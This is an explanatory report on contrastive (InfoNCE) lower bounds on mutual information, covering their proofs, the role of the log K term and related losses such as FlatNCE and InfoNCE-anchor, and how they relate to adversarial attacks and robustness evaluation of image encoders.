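# Contrastive lower bounds on mutual information and the robustness of learned representations

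## What are mutual information, learned representations and adversarial robustness?

Mutual information measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It comes from information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. Machine learning researchers use it to describe, and sometimes to train, neural networks that turn raw data such as images into learned representations, which are lists of numbers that other programs can use. It is especially important in contrastive learning, a family of training methods whose loss also gives a lower bound on mutual information. Adversarial robustness is how well these networks keep working when someone deliberately alters an input slightly to make them fail. Researchers have tried to connect mutual information and robustness by training networks on the bound in the hope of making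 them robust, and by attacking networks through the same loss.

### Encoders and representations

An encoder is a function g, in practice nearly always a neural network, that maps an input x, such as an image, to a vector z = g(x) of perhaps a few hundred numbers. This vector is the representation of x. A complete classifier is the composition h∘g, where h is a function that maps each vector to one of M labels. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (Zhu, Zhang and Evans, 2020) sets up the problem of robustness in this form. The form suits a common practice in which one group trains a large encoder on unlabelled data at great expense and many others build small classifiers on top of it.

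Researchers usually evaluate an encoder by testing it on a task. They freeze the encoder, run labelled images through it, and train a small classifier on the resulting vectors. The simplest choice is a linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the coordinates for each label and picks the label with the largest sum. Because a linear probe can learn only simple rules, high accuracy means that the encoder has already put the information about the labels in a form that is easy to use. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the encoder may have discarded the relevant information or kept it in a form that weighted sums cannot extract.

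Classifiers built on a shared encoder also share its weaknesses. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, describe how an attacker who can inspect a public encoder can fool a private classifier built on it, without any labels or access to the classifier. The attacker alters a picture of a cat, too slightly for a person to notice, until its representation is close to that of a dog. The classifier receives only the representation, so it outputs "dog".

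### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The entropy of a discrete random variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

This report uses natural logarithms, so entropy and mutual information are measured in nats. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, or 0.693 nats. A label drawn uniformly from M possibilities has an entropy of log M nats, which is 2.303 nats when M is ten. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y.

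The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same values:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence D(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping P and Q generally changes its value. Suppose the data follow P, a model predicts with Q, and the loss on each outcome x is −log Q(x). The model's average loss is then H(P) + D(P‖Q). This average is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, and the divergence is the part of it that comes from predicting with Q instead of P.

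Mutual information is the divergence between the true joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

$$I(X;Y) = D\big(p(x,y)\,\|\,p(x)\,p(y)\big) = H(X) - H(X|Y).$$

It is symmetric in X and Y, never negative, and zero exactly when the two are independent.

MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* uses a noisy disk drive as an introductory example, and its mutual information is easy to calculate. The drive stores a bit X and returns a bit Y that is wrong with probability f. Let X be a fair coin flip and f be 0.1. The two matching outcomes (0 read as 0, 1 read as 1) then have probability 0.45 each and the two errors 0.05 each, whereas under independence all four would have probability 0.25. The mutual information is the divergence between these distributions, 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.368 nats. The other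 formula gives the same value by subtracting the 0.325 nats of uncertainty that remain after one reads the drive from the initial 0.693. The drive therefore delivers only a little over half of the information in the bit, even though it is right nine times in ten.

Now copy Y onto a second drive of the same kind and call the result Z. The chance that Z differs from X is 0.18, and I(X;Z) falls to about 0.222 nats. It could not have risen. The data processing inequality states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then

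$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

An encoder's representation therefore cannot contain more information about an image's label than the image does, and no classifier, however large, can recover a distinction the encoder has erased.

The inequality becomes an equality when the processing is reversible. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare derive this by applying the inequality once to the map and once to its inverse. High mutual information therefore doesn't guarantee a useful representation. An encoder that encrypts every image with a fixed key preserves all the information, yet a linear probe on its output would do about as well as guessing. An encoder could also keep thousands of nats and still lose the ones that a task requires. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so its entropy could be as high as 17,000 nats, of which a ten-way label accounts for at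 most 2.3. The measure can also break down for continuous variables. According to the same notes, I(X;X) is infinite whenever X is not discrete, so the mutual information between a continuous input and the output of an invertible encoder is infinite too.

These formulas can't be evaluated directly for photographs, because nobody knows the probability distribution of photographs. Contrastive losses use samples instead. In InfoNCE, the best known of these losses, a model has to pick the true partner of an example from K candidates, which include the partner. Log K minus the expected loss is a lower bound on mutual information. The designer of the training is free to choose K, unlike M, the number of labels, which is set by the classification task.

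### Perturbations, attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input, chosen by an attacker to make a model fail. The attacker has a budget ε, which usually limits how much any single input value can change (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε). Robustness is usually tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes such as airplane and cat, with a budget of 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change each one by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unchanged images, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on images perturbed by a stated attack.

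The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here L is the model's loss on the correct label y, θ is the model's parameters, and the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value would increase the loss. The attack moves every value by α in that direction, so despite its name it increases the loss. The projection Π then brings any value more than ε from the original back within that limit. The attack needs labels only because this loss does. Petrov and Kwiatkowska replace the loss with the distance between the perturbed and original representations, and the same procedure then attacks an encoder directly.

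Adversarial training uses the attack as a source of training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation finds the worst perturbation of each example, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on it. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. On CIFAR-10, the group trained against seven PGD steps of size 2 with a perturbation budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Their network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network reached 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Adversarial training typically lowers clean accuracy.

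If the inner maximum were exact, a small training loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation does much damage on the training examples. PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the bound is close, because the final losses clustered tightly when they restarted the attack 100,000 times around individual images. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker, since a stronger attack might succeed where the tested one failed.

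### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Defences were often tested with weak attacks. A model masks its gradients when they do not lead towards its adversarial examples, so an attack that follows them fails even though a successful perturbation exists. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Some contained operations with no usable derivative. Others added randomness, which made a single gradient an unreliable estimate, or chained together so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers built attacks to get round each obstacle, and these defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practised it was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

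Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of gradient masking. A defence is suspect if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without access to gradients beats one with access, or random search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses. A larger perturbation budget should make attacks more successful, and attacks with an unlimited budget should always succeed. Many later authors treated passing these five checks as proof that their defence was sound, until Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. The problem persists, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a recent defence with masking that two existing tests would have exposed.

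Masking can also arise by accident when a classifier's logits, the raw scores it converts to label probabilities, are very large. Multiplying all the logits by a thousand changes none of the classifier's decisions, but it pushes the probability of the chosen label so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published model with this problem. The model kept 79.67% accuracy under an attack on its cross-entropy, close to its clean accuracy of 81.30%, but only 40.22% under a broader set of attacks. InfoNCE is also a cross-entropy, over K candidates instead of M labels, so attacks that use it can fail in the same way.

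That broader set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to need no tuning. It combines four attacks, two of which are versions of PGD with automatic step sizes. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between logits that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Across 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13. One defence fell from 31.4% to zero, while the model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

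Progress since then has been slow. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that relies on AutoAttack, lists 98 models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports that the most robust of them has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier has 99.5% clean accuracy. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy for a randomised defence, under the version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over random draws. Given how randomised defences have fared, that result is somewhat doubtful until someone has tested the method with attacks designed for it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the images that had fooled their best model and estimated that human accuracy under such attacks is about 90%,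 because some perturbations within the budget change what the picture appears to show. The right target for models is therefore below 100%.

### Information and behaviour under attack

There is reason to expect a link between mutual information and robustness, because a classifier cannot use information that its encoder has lost, whether the input is clean or perturbed. Zhu and colleagues build on this with worst-case mutual information, the smallest value that an attacker can force by shifting the input distribution. But ordinary mutual information is an average over the whole distribution, and it stays the same under any reversible transformation of the representation vectors, including encryption. Robustness depends on the worst point in a small region around each input, and on how far the vector moves when the input barely changes. It is therefore unclear whether a loss that certifies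 that a representation carries information about its input also implies anything about how that representation behaves under attack.

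## How does a contrastive loss bound mutual information from below?

A model that sees x can pick out the matching y from a set of unrelated ones if x carries a lot of information about y, but can only guess if x carries none. The InfoNCE bound is based on this connection. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced InfoNCE and derived the bound, but the derivation contains an approximation. A full proof came a year later, and more recent work has identified what the loss measures when it falls short of the mutual information.

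### The K-way task

Each round of the task starts with a positive pair (x, y₁) drawn from the joint distribution p(x,y). The other K−1 candidates, y₂ to y_K, are negatives. They come from the overall distribution p(y), independently of x, of y₁ and of one another. A critic f gives each candidate a score f(x,y), and a softmax turns the K scores into probabilities:

$$q(i\,|\,x,y_{1:K}) = \frac{e^{f(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(x,y_j)}}.$$

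The InfoNCE loss is the cross-entropy of this prediction, L = −E[log q(1|x,y₁:K)], where the expectation is over many rounds. The critic scores each candidate separately, so it gains nothing from the fact that the positive is always listed first. The bound is

$$I(X;Y) \ge \log K - L.$$

A critic that gives every candidate the same score has a loss of log K, so the bound is zero. If K is 4 and the critic always gives the positive a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.357 and the bound is 1.03 nats. A perfect critic has zero loss, so the bound reaches its maximum, log K. A critic that does worse than guessing gives a negative bound, which is valid but useless because mutual information is never negative.

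The two items can be any pair that belongs together, and the bound applies to the mutual information between the items chosen. In the speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues, x was a summary of the audio so far and y was a later 10-millisecond step, up to 12 steps ahead. Other systems pair two crops of one image, or an image with its own representation. The critic usually works on representations instead of raw inputs. According to *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021), it is typically a dot product of two representation vectors after a further learned transformation. The bound then applies to the information that the two vectors share, and by the data processing inequality, the original inputs share at least as much. Training adjusts the encoder and the critic together to raise the bound.

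In practice nobody draws the negatives separately. A training batch contains K positive pairs, and the partners of the other K−1 items serve as negatives for each x. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, write the resulting bound as

$$\log K - \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne i} e^{f(x_i,y_j)-f(x_i,y_i)}\Big)\Big].$$

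This expression depends only on differences between scores for the same x, so adding a constant to all the scores for one x does not change its value.

### The best critic and the 2018 derivation

Bayes' rule gives the best possible prediction. Suppose the positive is equally likely to be in any of the K positions. The probability that it is candidate i is then

$$p(i\,|\,x,y_{1:K}) = \frac{r(x,y_i)}{\sum_{j} r(x,y_j)}, \qquad r(x,y)=\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}.$$

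The density ratio r(x,y) is the factor by which y becomes more likely once x is known. Mutual information is the average of log r(x,y) over positive pairs. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so the best critic is f(x,y) = log r(x,y) + c(x), where c(x) can be any function of x because the softmax cancels it. The best critic is the same for every K.

For example, let x be one of eight equally likely symbols and let y be an exact copy of it. The ratio p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y)) is 8 when the symbols match and 0 when they don't, so the mutual information is log 8, or 2.08 nats. The best critic can identify the positive with certainty unless a negative happens to be the same symbol.

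Van den Oord and colleagues insert the best critic into the loss and proceed as follows, where L* is the lowest achievable loss:

$$\begin{aligned}
L^* &= \mathbb{E}\log\Big[1+\frac{1}{r(x,y_1)}\sum_{k=2}^{K} r(x,y_k)\Big]\\
&\approx \mathbb{E}\log\Big[1+\frac{K-1}{r(x,y_1)}\Big]\\
&\ge \mathbb{E}\log\Big[\frac{K}{r(x,y_1)}\Big] = \log K - I(X;Y).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line replaces the sum over the negatives with its expected value. For a y drawn from p(y), the ratio averages 1, so K−1 negatives contribute K−1 on average. The third line then reduces the expression a little further, and rearranging gives the bound. Any other critic has a higher loss, which lowers log K − L, so the bound holds for all critics.

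The approximation leaves a gap in this argument because its error has the wrong sign. The logarithm is concave, so replacing a fluctuating sum with its mean can only raise the result. The second line is therefore at least as large as L*, and showing that it exceeds log K − I doesn't show that L* does. With eight symbols and K = 4, L* is 0.247, the approximation gives 0.318, and log K − I is −0.693. The conclusion is therefore correct in this example, even though the derivation doesn't establish it. *CLOOB* (2021), which proposes a different contrastive loss for models of images and text, also objects that it is unclear how to ensure the assumption behind this step.

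The last step needs the inequality 1 + (K−1)/r ≥ K/r to hold only on average, which it does. It fails for individual pairs with r below 1, which are pairs that occur together less often than chance would predict. The noisy disk drive described earlier produces such a pair, with r equal to 0.2, whenever it misreads a bit. With K = 2, the two sides are then 6 and 10. The difference between the logarithms of the two sides, averaged over positive pairs, equals the average of r log((r+K−1)/K) over independent pairs. That function is convex in r, and r averages 1 over independent pairs, so by Jensen's inequality the function's average is at least its value at r = 1, which is zero.

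### A proof for every critic and every K

Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, gave what they describe as the first proof that InfoNCE is a lower bound. They start from an older inequality due to Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. For any two distributions P and Q and any positive function ρ,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) \ge 1 + \mathbb{E}_P[\log\rho] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\rho].$$

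This follows from log t ≤ t − 1 by substituting t = ρQ/P, averaging over P and rearranging. The two sides are equal when ρ = P/Q.

The proof begins by adding the negatives to the mutual information. They are independent of both x and y₁, so they provide no information about x, and

$$I(X;Y_1) = I(X;\,Y_1,\dots,Y_K).$$

Now let P be the distribution of a normal round of the task, and let Q be the distribution of a round in which y₁ is also an independent draw. The divergence between P and Q is the mutual information on the right. Apply the inequality to it with

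$$\rho(x,y_{1:K}) = \frac{e^{f(x,y_1)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f(x,y_k)}}.$$

Under Q, all K candidates are independent draws from the same distribution, so ρ would have the same average with any other candidate in the numerator. Averaging the numerator over all K choices makes it equal to the denominator, so the average of ρ under Q is 1. This cancels the 1 at the start of the inequality and leaves I(X;Y) ≥ E_P[log ρ] = log K − L.

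The bound holds even for an untrained critic and at K = 2, although it may then be very weak. The loss must be the expected loss on fresh data, because a critic that has memorised its training pairs can have a low loss on them even when the mutual information is small. Poole and colleagues restricted their analysis to unlimited data, where this problem doesn't arise.

The form of ρ also explains why the bound usually isn't exact. Equality requires ρ to be r(x,y₁), which doesn't depend on the negatives. But ρ does depend on them, and it can't exceed K because the score in its numerator is also a term in its denominator's sum. *Tight Mutual Information Estimation With Contrastive Fenchel-Legendre Optimization* (2021) derives the bound the same way and argues that it becomes exact as K goes to infinity. *CLOOB* proves the bound using an approximating distribution for the positive instead of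 the inequality of Nguyen and colleagues.

### Why the negatives must be independent

The first step of the proof fails if the negatives carry information about x, because the full set of candidates can then share more information with x than the positive does alone. Tschannen and colleagues point out that the rest of the proof still holds when dependent pairs share a batch, but it bounds the information x shares with the full set. InfoNCE is then neither a lower nor an upper bound on I(X;Y).

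They constructed a Gaussian example of the problem. Each pair (x, y) in a batch is the sum of a component shared by the whole batch and a component of its own. The correlation between x and y is −0.5 in the shared component and 0.9 in the individual one, but only 0.2 over many batches, so the true mutual information is 0.020 nats. In a large batch, however, the other candidates reveal the shared component, and the information about x in all the candidates together approaches 0.38 nats. The proof therefore guarantees only that InfoNCE stays below this larger value, which is nearly twenty times the true mutual information.

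Changing how negatives are sampled can also break the bound. In the eight-symbol example, errors come only from negatives that match the positive, so a designer might remove all such negatives. A perfect critic then has zero loss for any K. With K = 64, log K − L is 4.16 nats, twice the mutual information.

Violating the condition doesn't necessarily harm training. Van den Oord and colleagues compared several ways of choosing negatives for their speech model by measuring how accurately a linear probe could identify speech sounds from the representations. Accuracy was 64.6% when the negatives came from a mixture of speakers and 65.2% when they came only from the same recording as the positive. It fell to 57.3% when the mixture excluded that recording, even though this variant is the closest to the independent sampling that the bound requires. A likely reason is that a critic can often reject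 another person's speech by the voice alone, but has to use the content to reject negatives from the same recording.

### What InfoNCE measures

With valid negatives and a perfect critic, InfoNCE still doesn't equal the mutual information. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, identify the quantity it does equal. Fix x, and let P_i be the distribution of the K candidates when the positive is in position i. Let P̄ be the equal mixture of P₁ to P_K, which describes the candidates when the position is unknown. Then

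$$\log K - L^* = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} D(P_i\,\|\,\bar P)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is a K-way Jensen-Shannon divergence. The ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions with their average, and the K-way version does the same for K distributions. Here it measures how much information the candidates give about the position of the positive. Since there are only K positions, it can't exceed log K.

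Mutual information compares each P_i with a different distribution: pure noise, in which all K candidates are independent draws and there is no positive. Call this distribution N. The negatives have the same distribution under P_i and N, so they cancel, and D(P_i‖N) is simply the divergence between p(y|x) and p(y). Its average over x is I(X;Y). Subtracting the two expressions gives the exact gap:

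$$I(X;Y) - (\log K - L^*) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D(\bar P\,\|\,N)\big].$$

The InfoNCE loss can't reflect information that helps distinguish a set containing a positive from a set with none, because every set in the task contains a positive. The gap between InfoNCE and the mutual information is zero only if the two kinds of set have the same distribution, which requires r = 1 everywhere. So at every finite K, InfoNCE is strictly below the mutual information unless x and y are independent. The gap shrinks as K grows, because one positive is harder to detect among more negatives.

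In the eight-symbol example, the best critic's loss depends only on how many negatives match x. If n of them match, the critic must divide its probability equally among n + 1 identical candidates, so its loss is log(n + 1). Each negative matches with probability 1/8. At K = 4, no negatives match in 67% of rounds, one matches in 29%, and two or three match in the remaining 4%. The average loss is 0.247 nats, and subtracting it from log 4 gives a lower bound of 1.14 nats.

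| K | Ceiling, log K (nats) | Best InfoNCE bound (nats) | Gap to the true 2.08 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.83 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 2.02 | 0.06 |

At K = 8 the ceiling equals the mutual information, but the best bound is only three quarters of it. A ceiling above the true value is therefore not enough to make the bound tight.

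Ryu and colleagues also state a closed-form upper limit on what InfoNCE can reach at a given K, but this part of their theorem is wrong. Its proof applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction. If one variable takes two equally likely values, the other is an exact copy of it, and K = 2, then the negative matches the positive half the time. InfoNCE can therefore reach 0.5 bits at best, but their formula allows only 0.415 bits. The K-way Jensen-Shannon result doesn't depend on this step.

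A real critic is not perfect, which adds a second shortfall. The full accounting for any critic is

$$I(X;Y) = (\log K - L) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[D(\bar P\,\|\,N)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D(p(i|x,y_{1:K})\,\|\,q(i|x,y_{1:K}))\big],$$

where the last term is the average divergence of the critic's predictions from the correct probabilities. Both of the added terms are non-negative, so a high value of log K − L is proof of high mutual information. A fall in log K − L is ambiguous, because one of the other terms may have risen instead. Suppose someone replaces every copied symbol with a different one according to a fixed code. The mutual information remains 2.08 nats, since the code is reversible. A critic trained on the original copies, however, now gives the positive a low score every time, and log K − L drops below zero. An attacker who perturbs an encoder's input can have the same effect on a fixed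 critic. To show that information had been lost, one would need an upper bound on mutual information, and InfoNCE doesn't supply one.

### Adding an anchor class

If the critic gave the density ratio r itself, one could estimate mutual information by averaging log r over positive pairs, which is called a plug-in estimate. An InfoNCE critic is unsuitable for this because of the arbitrary c(x). In the eight-symbol example, a critic that gives non-matches an exponentiated score of zero would make the same predictions whether it gave matches a score of 8 or 8,000. The plug-in estimate would be 2.08 nats with a score of 8 and 8.99 nats with a score of 8,000.

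Ryu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by adding the missing case to the task. Their method, InfoNCE-anchor, has a class 0, the anchor, in which all K candidates are noise. The designer chooses a weight ν for this class relative to each of the others, and the correct probabilities become

$$p(0\,|\,x,y_{1:K}) = \frac{\nu}{\nu+\sum_j r(x,y_j)}, \qquad p(i\,|\,x,y_{1:K}) = \frac{r(x,y_i)}{\nu+\sum_j r(x,y_j)}.$$

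The constant ν fixes the scale of the exponentiated scores. Multiplying all of them for one x by the same factor now changes the predictions, so the loss is lowest only when they equal the ratios. In the eight-symbol example, suppose ν = 1 and exactly one candidate matches. That candidate could be a positive, which always matches, or a noise sample, which matches with probability 1/8. The correct probability of class 0 is therefore 1/9, and the critic produces it only if the match has an exponentiated score of 8. The logarithm of 8 is the mutual information. Setting ν to zero gives InfoNCE, which leaves the scale free.

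The researchers tested the method on Gaussian data, images of handwritten digits and numerical representations of film reviews. They used a public benchmark with true mutual information from 2 to 10 bits (1.4 to 6.9 nats). With batches of 64, InfoNCE estimates cannot exceed 6 bits. InfoNCE-anchor tracked the true values more closely than any other estimator across the three kinds of data. A version with a single candidate, trained only to distinguish true pairs from random ones, did about as well on the Gaussian data but worse on images and text. Using many candidates therefore seems to help even when the loss isn't used as the estimate.

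A fixed scale also makes scores comparable between different values of x, so a single threshold can be applied to all of them. An ordinary InfoNCE critic isn't suited to this, because each x can have its own scale. Ryu and colleagues applied a threshold to the estimated log ratio to predict which proteins interact. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that an interacting pair scores higher than a non-interacting one. InfoNCE-anchor reached 0.97 for ligands and their receptors, against 0.95 for the single-candidate version. For kinases and their targets the figures were 0.80 and 0.77, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. However, more accurate estimates did not produce better representations.

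The plug-in estimate also lacks the guarantee that makes InfoNCE useful as evidence, because errors in the critic can push it above the true mutual information. If a critic overstates every ratio by a factor of two, the plug-in estimate is 0.69 nats too high, but the InfoNCE bound from the same critic doesn't change.

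## What does the log K term do?

In the bound log K − L, the loss L depends on the critic and the data, while log K depends only on the number of candidates the designer chose. The bound cannot exceed log K, and comparisons between tasks with different values of K must include this term. When K is fixed, log K has no effect on training.

### The ceiling

The loss can't be negative, so log K − L can't exceed log K. With 256 candidates, the bound is at most 5.55 nats, whatever the true mutual information. Each doubling of K raises this maximum by only 0.69 nats but quadruples the number of critic scores, because a batch of K pairs needs K² of them, as Song and Ermon (2019) point out in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*. A bound of 20 nats would need at least 485 million candidates.

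The log K ceiling is harmless when the mutual information is small. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) applies InfoNCE to physics problems where the mutual information is at most a few bits, so a modest K is enough. Images can share far more information than that with their representations. Suppose an attack reduces the mutual information between an encoder's input and output from 50 nats to 20. With K = 256, the bound could be close to 5.5 nats both before and after the attack, so a steady bound near the ceiling doesn't prove that information has been kept.

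The ceiling also limits what training can reward. Suppose two views of a scene show the same nine characters, each drawn independently from 50 possibilities. The views share 35.2 nats. An encoder that recognises two of the characters captures only 7.8 nats, but this is nearly always enough to pick the true partner from 256 candidates, because only one random scene in 2,500 matches both characters. The encoder's bound is 5.48 nats, and recognising the other seven characters would add just 0.07.

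*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in video. A model can often pick the true next frame from random ones by tracking a few objects, so training does little to make it represent the rest. Ozair and colleagues found that encoders trained on such bounds learned incomplete representations in both artificial and real tasks. Their remedy limits how fast the critic's score can change with its input, so that a small difference in input can't produce a large gap in scores.

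### Gradients and raw losses

At a fixed K, log K is a constant, so its gradient is zero. Minimising L and maximising log K − L are therefore the same training procedure, and PGD finds the same perturbations with either. The constant matters only when a program uses the value of the bound itself, for example by comparing it with a threshold.

K still affects the gradient through the softmax denominator. If q₁ is the probability that the critic gives the positive and q_j the probability that it gives negative j, then

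$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x,y_1)} = -(1-q_1), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x,y_j)} = q_j.$$

Adding negatives lowers q₁ and so strengthens the gradient. It also makes it likelier that some negatives resemble the positive, and these get the largest q_j. Suppose a critic always scores the positive 5 higher than every negative:

| K | Probability of the positive, q₁ | Loss L (nats) | Bound, log K − L (nats) |
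|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.908 | 0.10 | 2.68 |
| 256 | 0.368 | 1.00 | 4.55 |
| 4,096 | 0.035 | 3.35 | 4.96 |

The scores are equally good in every row, yet the loss grows almost 500-fold. Someone comparing raw losses would conclude that the critic had become much worse, even though the bound had risen. A loss of 1.00 is good with 256 candidates but worse than guessing with two.

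Adding log K back solves only part of the problem, because the bound itself depends on K. A fair comparison between two encoders, or between clean and perturbed inputs, uses the same K throughout, though not necessarily the K used in training. Poole and colleagues note that the best critic is the same for every K, so one can train it with small batches. They add that measuring high mutual information accurately still takes a large batch at test time.

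### Counting the candidates

Some papers use K for the number of negatives alone. *Rethinking InfoNCE* (Wu, Wu and Huang, 2021) has K negatives and one positive, so its bound is log(K+1) − L. This is the same bound, because the constant is still the logarithm of the total number of candidates. Mixing the two conventions matters mainly when there are few candidates. With four candidates, using log 5 instead of log 4 adds 0.22 nats that the proof doesn't support, but with 256 candidates the same mistake adds only 0.004.

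A log(K−1) term can come from an approximation. One derivation in *Tight Mutual Information Estimation With Contrastive Fenchel-Legendre Optimization* starts from log K − E[log(1 + (K−1)/r)], where r is the density ratio of the positive pair. Dropping the first 1 inside the logarithm gives I(X;Y) + log K − log(K−1). This slightly exceeds the mutual information, so it approximates the bound for large K but isn't itself a lower bound.

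It can also appear because someone has left the positive out of the denominator, which is a more serious change. Let S be the sum of the negatives' exponentiated scores relative to the positive's:

$$S = \sum_{j=2}^{K} e^{f(x,y_j)-f(x,y_1)}.$$

The InfoNCE loss is the average of log(1 + S), where the 1 is the positive's own term. Without that term, the loss becomes L′ = E[log S] and the matching expression is log(K−1) − L′, which has no upper limit and is not a lower bound on mutual information. In the earlier example of an exact copy of one of eight symbols, with a single negative, the negative fails to match seven times in eight. If the critic scores matches s and everything else 0, log(K−1) − L′ equals 7s/8. For s = 10 that is 8.75 nats, more than four times the true mutual information of 2.08 nats. A negative loss is a sign of this variant, since the InfoNCE loss is never below zero.

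### FlatNCE

Leaving out the positive can still help training. In *Simpler, Faster, Stronger*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021) consider training near the ceiling, where S is almost zero. The gradient of log(1 + S) is ∇S/(1 + S), which vanishes along with S. Rounding makes this worse, because in 16-bit arithmetic 1 + S rounds to 1 once S is below about 0.0005. The gradient of log S is ∇S/S, which doesn't vanish along with S because dividing by S cancels the overall scale.

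Chen and colleagues' loss, FlatNCE, is S divided by a copy of S that the software treats as a constant. Its value is always 1, but its gradient is ∇S/S. FlatNCE can't literally be a lower bound on mutual information, though Chen and colleagues call it one, because it equals 1 even for independent variables, whose mutual information is 0. The quantity log(K−1) − L′, whose gradient has the same size and the opposite sign, isn't a lower bound either, because it can exceed the mutual information, as the eight-symbol example showed.

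The practical results are better supported. The researchers compared FlatNCE with SimCLR, a popular method that trains image encoders with InfoNCE on pairs of randomly altered copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, FlatNCE with batches of 16 matched SimCLR with batches of 128, though larger batches still improved both. After training on the large ImageNet dataset, FlatNCE encoders outperformed SimCLR encoders on all six other datasets tested, by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

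They also re-estimated the mutual information during training with a very large pool of negatives. The ordinary batch estimates for FlatNCE and SimCLR both levelled off at log K, but the large-pool estimate kept rising under FlatNCE and stagnated under SimCLR. Across saved versions of the encoders, the large-pool estimate correlated with classification accuracy (r = 0.65), while the batch estimate showed no evident correlation.

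When an attack targets a single input with fixed candidates, the gradients of the two losses differ only by the positive factor (1 + S)/S, so they point in the same direction. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it takes the same steps with either loss unless rounding masks the gradient, as with the oversized logits described earlier.

### Classification with M labels

A similar constant appears in ordinary classification, where the "number of classes" is the number of labels, M. A classifier's cross-entropy is H(Y|X) plus the average divergence of its predictions from the correct probabilities. It is therefore at least H(Y|X), and

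$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) \ge H(Y) - \text{cross-entropy}.$$

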